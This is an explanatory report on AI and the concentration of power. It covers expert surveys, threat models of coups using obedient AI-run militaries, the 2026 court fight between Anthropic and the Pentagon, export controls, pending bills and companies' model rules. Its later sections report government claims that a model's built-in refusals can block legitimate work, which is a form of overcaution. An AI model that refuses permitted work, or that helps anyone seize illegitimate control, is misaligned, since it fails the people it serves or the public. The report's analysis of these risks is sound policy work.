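Asked for their three greatest concerns, 23.5 percent of the experts included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks came up more often, at 26.8 percent. The experts also expected safeguards to be less effective against concentrated power than against reckless competition. One reasoned that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes the concentration of power hard to reverse by technical means.

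The 18 percent covers more than the chance of a coup. The category includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe could mean a financial loss of more than $100 billion as well as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The average is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 12.1 to 24.8 percent. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and earlier research found that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. The ranking is therefore more useful than the percentages, and it shows that many specialists consider concentrated power about as serious as the better-known dangers of weapons and cyberattacks.

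### Reasons for doubt

If capable AI spreads quickly, anyone plotting to take power will face opponents who have it too. The 2026 market gives this view some support, because several companies have models of similar ability and open-weight models follow within months. Forethought replies that companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and that a lead of a few months could become very large once AI speeds up AI research. Wide access to AI would also do little to stop a president whose military robots obeyed only him. He would not need better AI than Google or China, and citizens would still face armed robots even if they had excellent chatbots.

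Democratic institutions may also be tougher than these accounts suggest. 80,000 Hours concedes that voters, journalists and others who have power now will fight hard to keep it if they can tell what is happening, and that existing laws may be enough. Coups are rare in mature democracies, which supports this view, but that record comes from a time when all soldiers and officials were human, so it cannot show what would happen without them. A better reason for optimism is probably that an army would normally take years to replace its soldiers with machines. Legislatures could use those years to decide whom the machines must obey, unless a war or a sudden jump in AI made everyone hurry.

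The argument depends on machines that do not yet exist. By late 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies and had become very good at finding security flaws, but no country had robots that could replace its army. A sensible plotter might also hesitate to rely on AI that its developers cannot fully control. Forethought wants safeguards in place before AI can help with a coup, because they would be hard to introduce afterwards. This reasoning is convincing for cheap measures such as audits, which are worth having anyway because they can reveal AI with dangerous aims of its own. Burdensome restrictions on the army or the economy need stronger evidence.

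Some concentration of power might make AI safer. A single developer would have less reason to neglect safety because it would have no competitors, and fewer people would have access to dangerous tools. 80,000 Hours replies that the struggle to become that single developer could make everyone more reckless, and that regulation and international agreements could reduce the same risks. It acknowledges that the overall balance is unclear.

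### Guarding against one group by empowering another

Closely supervising AI companies makes it harder for an executive to seize power, but 80,000 Hours warns that it may make it easier for government officials. Fear of a foreign country can also make it easier to seize power. If the United States merged its AI companies into one secret project to stay ahead of China, it would create the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a fictional scenario in which the government sets up such a project. The president tries to block a merger that would give one company most of the country's AI computing power, but gives up when the project's economic forecasts show China overtaking America.

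Amodei's ranking supports a version of this argument, since he wants democracies to arm themselves with AI against autocracies. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that an autocratic government mainly threatens its own people, as Amodei accepts in the case of China, and that other countries should worry about whether it is aggressive. The distinction is useful, but a government that is peaceful today may become aggressive once it has a decisive advantage. The Decoder reports that other critics accuse Anthropic of stirring up fear to limit competition, or point to its contract with the Pentagon.

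Warnings about coups can do harm. They may give ambitious people ideas, and anyone who believes a rival is about to seize power has a reason to move first. 80,000 Hours therefore favors measures that are hard to abuse, such as audits and public information about what models can do, over detailed descriptions of how a coup might work.

In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes restraining both governments and companies. He writes that AI may soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". To restrain governments, he would have courts and legislatures oversee autonomous weapons alongside commanders, perhaps by giving judges an off switch, and would ban the weapons' use at home. He would also give anyone facing legal action by the state the right to AI as capable as the state's own.

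For companies, he proposes regulation and a stronger separation of powers than private firms usually have. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023 showed that such a body needs practical power as well as legal authority.

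## Governments and AI companies: who decides how the strongest models are used

In 2026 a dispute over who controls powerful AI reached the American courts. Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude for two purposes, and the government tried to cut the company off from federal business. A few months later the government began to influence when companies could release their newest models, under rules it has not published.

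### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The fullest public account of what went wrong is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails between the company and the government. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets by itself. The department accepted these terms for some time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after an 18-month review and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

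That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept the government's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflict, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that national security depends on it.

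Amodei publicly refused two days later. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to its demand. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

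Anthropic had limited power over military operations. Once it has delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, it cannot change the model, switch it off or see how anyone uses it, so its limits on military use were only promises in a contract. The department's best evidence that Anthropic had a veto was an account of a December 2025 meeting by Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations. He said Anthropic's leaders told officials that they would have to call the company for permission, in real time, for an exception to one of the two limits. A commander could reasonably object to making such a call in the middle of an operation, but the department could have used another company's model for that work.

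### Two courts disagree

Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief that two courts heard the case because Hegseth had used two different laws against the company. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

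| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Claude's refusals of government requests | A health agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem | Evidence that built-in limits can block government work |
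| A question Anthropic raised about an overseas operation | Amodei confirmed that he had no objection | It left the department unsure whether Claude would do what was needed |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful |

Lin found the government's evidence thin. Michael had written a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. When it became clear that the company could not do this, the government argued instead that Anthropic might supply a poisoned update. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is odd if he suspected the company of sabotage.

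Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, relied on the order of events. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes him noting that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding and had still won the $200 million agreement. The government acted only when negotiations failed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorise the exclusion at all.

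Katsas's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's views alone did not cause the break. It is weaker at explaining why the government reacted so harshly. A customer who dislikes a contract can buy from somebody else, as Anthropic's lawyer told the judges in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But Hegseth also told private contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic, and Lin found no law that let him do so. The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because Lin agreed that the department may choose its own suppliers.

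On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample.

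Anthropic may win in court and still lose the Pentagon as a customer, because neither case could force the department to buy Claude again. After Lin's ruling, Michael confirmed that the department still considered the company a risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that by June the department was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's technology.

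### Early access and export controls

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the White House wanted to examine such models before the public could use them. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Trump postponed an order on the subject, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says he dropped a planned 90-day review after industry leaders made the same argument. The order he signed on 2 June invited developers to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. It expressly created no licensing requirement, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

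Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further by putting Anthropic's two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls three days after their launch. According to the EFF, a digital rights group, the controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models. Export rules can apply inside the United States too, because officials may count giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export. A company that sells access online can't easily check every user's nationality, and Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone.

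Around two weeks later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let a listed group of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence, Tech Policy Press reports. Both models returned to general use on 1 July. In the meantime OpenAI had prepared to release GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

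The legal basis for the controls was doubtful. The Commerce Department relied partly on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export law "a strained fit" for a model that stays on its developer's computers, because the answers it might give a foreigner do not exist yet. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for models' parameters, but the Trump administration had cancelled it in May 2025.

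### Why critics call this licensing

No American law requires a licence to release an AI model, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal site Lawfare, describes the new arrangement as a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank where Conner works, argues that "no single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one."

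A developer may legally decline the 30-day review. But the June controls showed that officials can take a finished product off the market within days, at great cost to its maker, so developers have good reason to submit their models, wait, and accept a limited release if officials ask for one. OpenAI accepted a limited release two weeks after the controls on Anthropic. R Street, which usually disagrees with American Progress about regulation, also concluded that Commerce had imposed the advance clearance that Trump's order had disclaimed.

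The evidence is still only one forced withdrawal and one requested delay, both in the same month. It is hard to know what has happened since, because the administration has not published its framework. Conner notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether a company may also share its models with foreign governments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy to obtain the framework. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information.

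The formal licensing that Trump ruled out would normally at least have included published conditions and a way to appeal. The present arrangement is worse for developers on both points.

### Elections, refusals and favours

Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". His argument rests on the fact that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive like Amodei. This is a strong argument about military operations. It would be stronger if the army depended on a single supplier, but Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. The phrase "all lawful uses" also leaves much to the executive branch, which makes the first judgement about what is lawful, often in secret. Congress is also elected, and a law on AI surveillance of Americans would settle the matter with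 more authority than a company's contract or a secretary's memo.

The opposing argument is that suppliers can check an overreaching government by refusing to cooperate, as soldiers and officials have done. This works only if other suppliers also refuse. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei privately dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater", though as Anthropic's chief executive he was not a neutral judge of a competitor. Employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, so some resistance may come from staff even when their employers cooperate.

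Punishing a company that refuses can also deter others from refusing. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. When the Washington court declined to suspend one of them in April, it described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". But other companies were watching, and a supplier with fewer customers than Anthropic might not survive such a loss.

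A third argument is that officials who act in secret and at their own discretion can help friends and hurt critics. Lin's ruling supports this directly, since she found that the government had punished a critic and used national security as a pretext. Calvert (2026) draws a similar lesson in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*. If Lin is right, this was a form of threat inflation in which the supposed threat was an American company rather than a foreign rival.

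The evidence of favouritism in the June export controls is weaker. Just Security, a legal site, found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, and reported speculation about a link to the Pentagon dispute. But Mythos was unusually dangerous in the wrong hands, other officials had been working amicably with Anthropic on it since April, and OpenAI soon had to limit a release too. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the government's reasons. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that Trump's order was designed to avoid ordinary rulemaking and the courts. Published rules would make abuse easier to detect and help honest officials show that they had treated companies alike.

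### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier models, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Transformer compares the proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Proposal | Power over a model | Possible checks on that power |
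|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, by Representative Lori Trahan | The government could block a dangerous model, but would set no binding federal safety standards | Courts, though they would have no binding standard to measure the model against |
| MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Courts, but the model would stay off the market while they decided |
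| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | The government could block a model, place evaluators inside companies and limit how fast capabilities grow | Courts, which would also hear claims against developers from third parties harmed by their models' unintended actions |

The new power would therefore go to the department that stopped Anthropic's models in June, and the president can dismiss the secretary who runs it. Anyone who fears a vindictive administration has reason to worry about all three proposals. The MONITOR Act would give officials the most leverage over an ordinary release, because they could stop a model by doing nothing. The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest into how companies develop models, although most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Its evaluators resemble those in Amodei's November proposals.

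Even so, a developer might be better protected under these bills than it is now. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets people ask a court whether a federal agency acted lawfully and gave sensible reasons. Lin relied on it in the Pentagon case. But Congress exempted most export control decisions from such review, so a company in Anthropic's position in June has few grounds for a challenge. Decisions under a new licensing law would be open to review unless Congress added a similar exemption. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of models' parameters should also include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether parameters count as speech.

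None of the proposals would override stronger state laws. States could go on restricting a model that a friendly federal regulator had approved.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values and conduct it wants from the model. The version published in January 2026 includes a short list of things Claude must never do, one of which is to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. In less extreme cases, Claude should judge whether someone is seeking power by a fair process, remains answerable to courts, voters and the press, and is acting openly. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

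Anthropic's constitution covers the models it offers to the public, and the company has acknowledged that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has only some of the commercial model's protections. The rules may therefore be weakest in these agencies, where people plotting to seize power would most need AI.

Besides its charter, OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The 2025 version ruled out using the models for mass surveillance or for eroding participation in civic life. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency.

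Each company can change its rules without outside approval. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on military uses from its usage policy in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance in February 2025. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on the Pentagon in a few months of negotiation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the company's directors, so it could resist a bad change, but the public has no say. Telling a model to refuse even Anthropic also protects people only until Anthropic trains the next model.

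The government can press for changes too, through contracts or by threatening to use the Defense Production Act. In the Washington ruling, Katsas counted the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude among the reasons the department could lawfully exclude the company. To a general, a model that might refuse an illegal order might also refuse a legal one by mistake. If the ruling stands, a company that trains its models to refuse may give the Pentagon a reason to exclude it, and a competitor that leaves out such training may win the contract.
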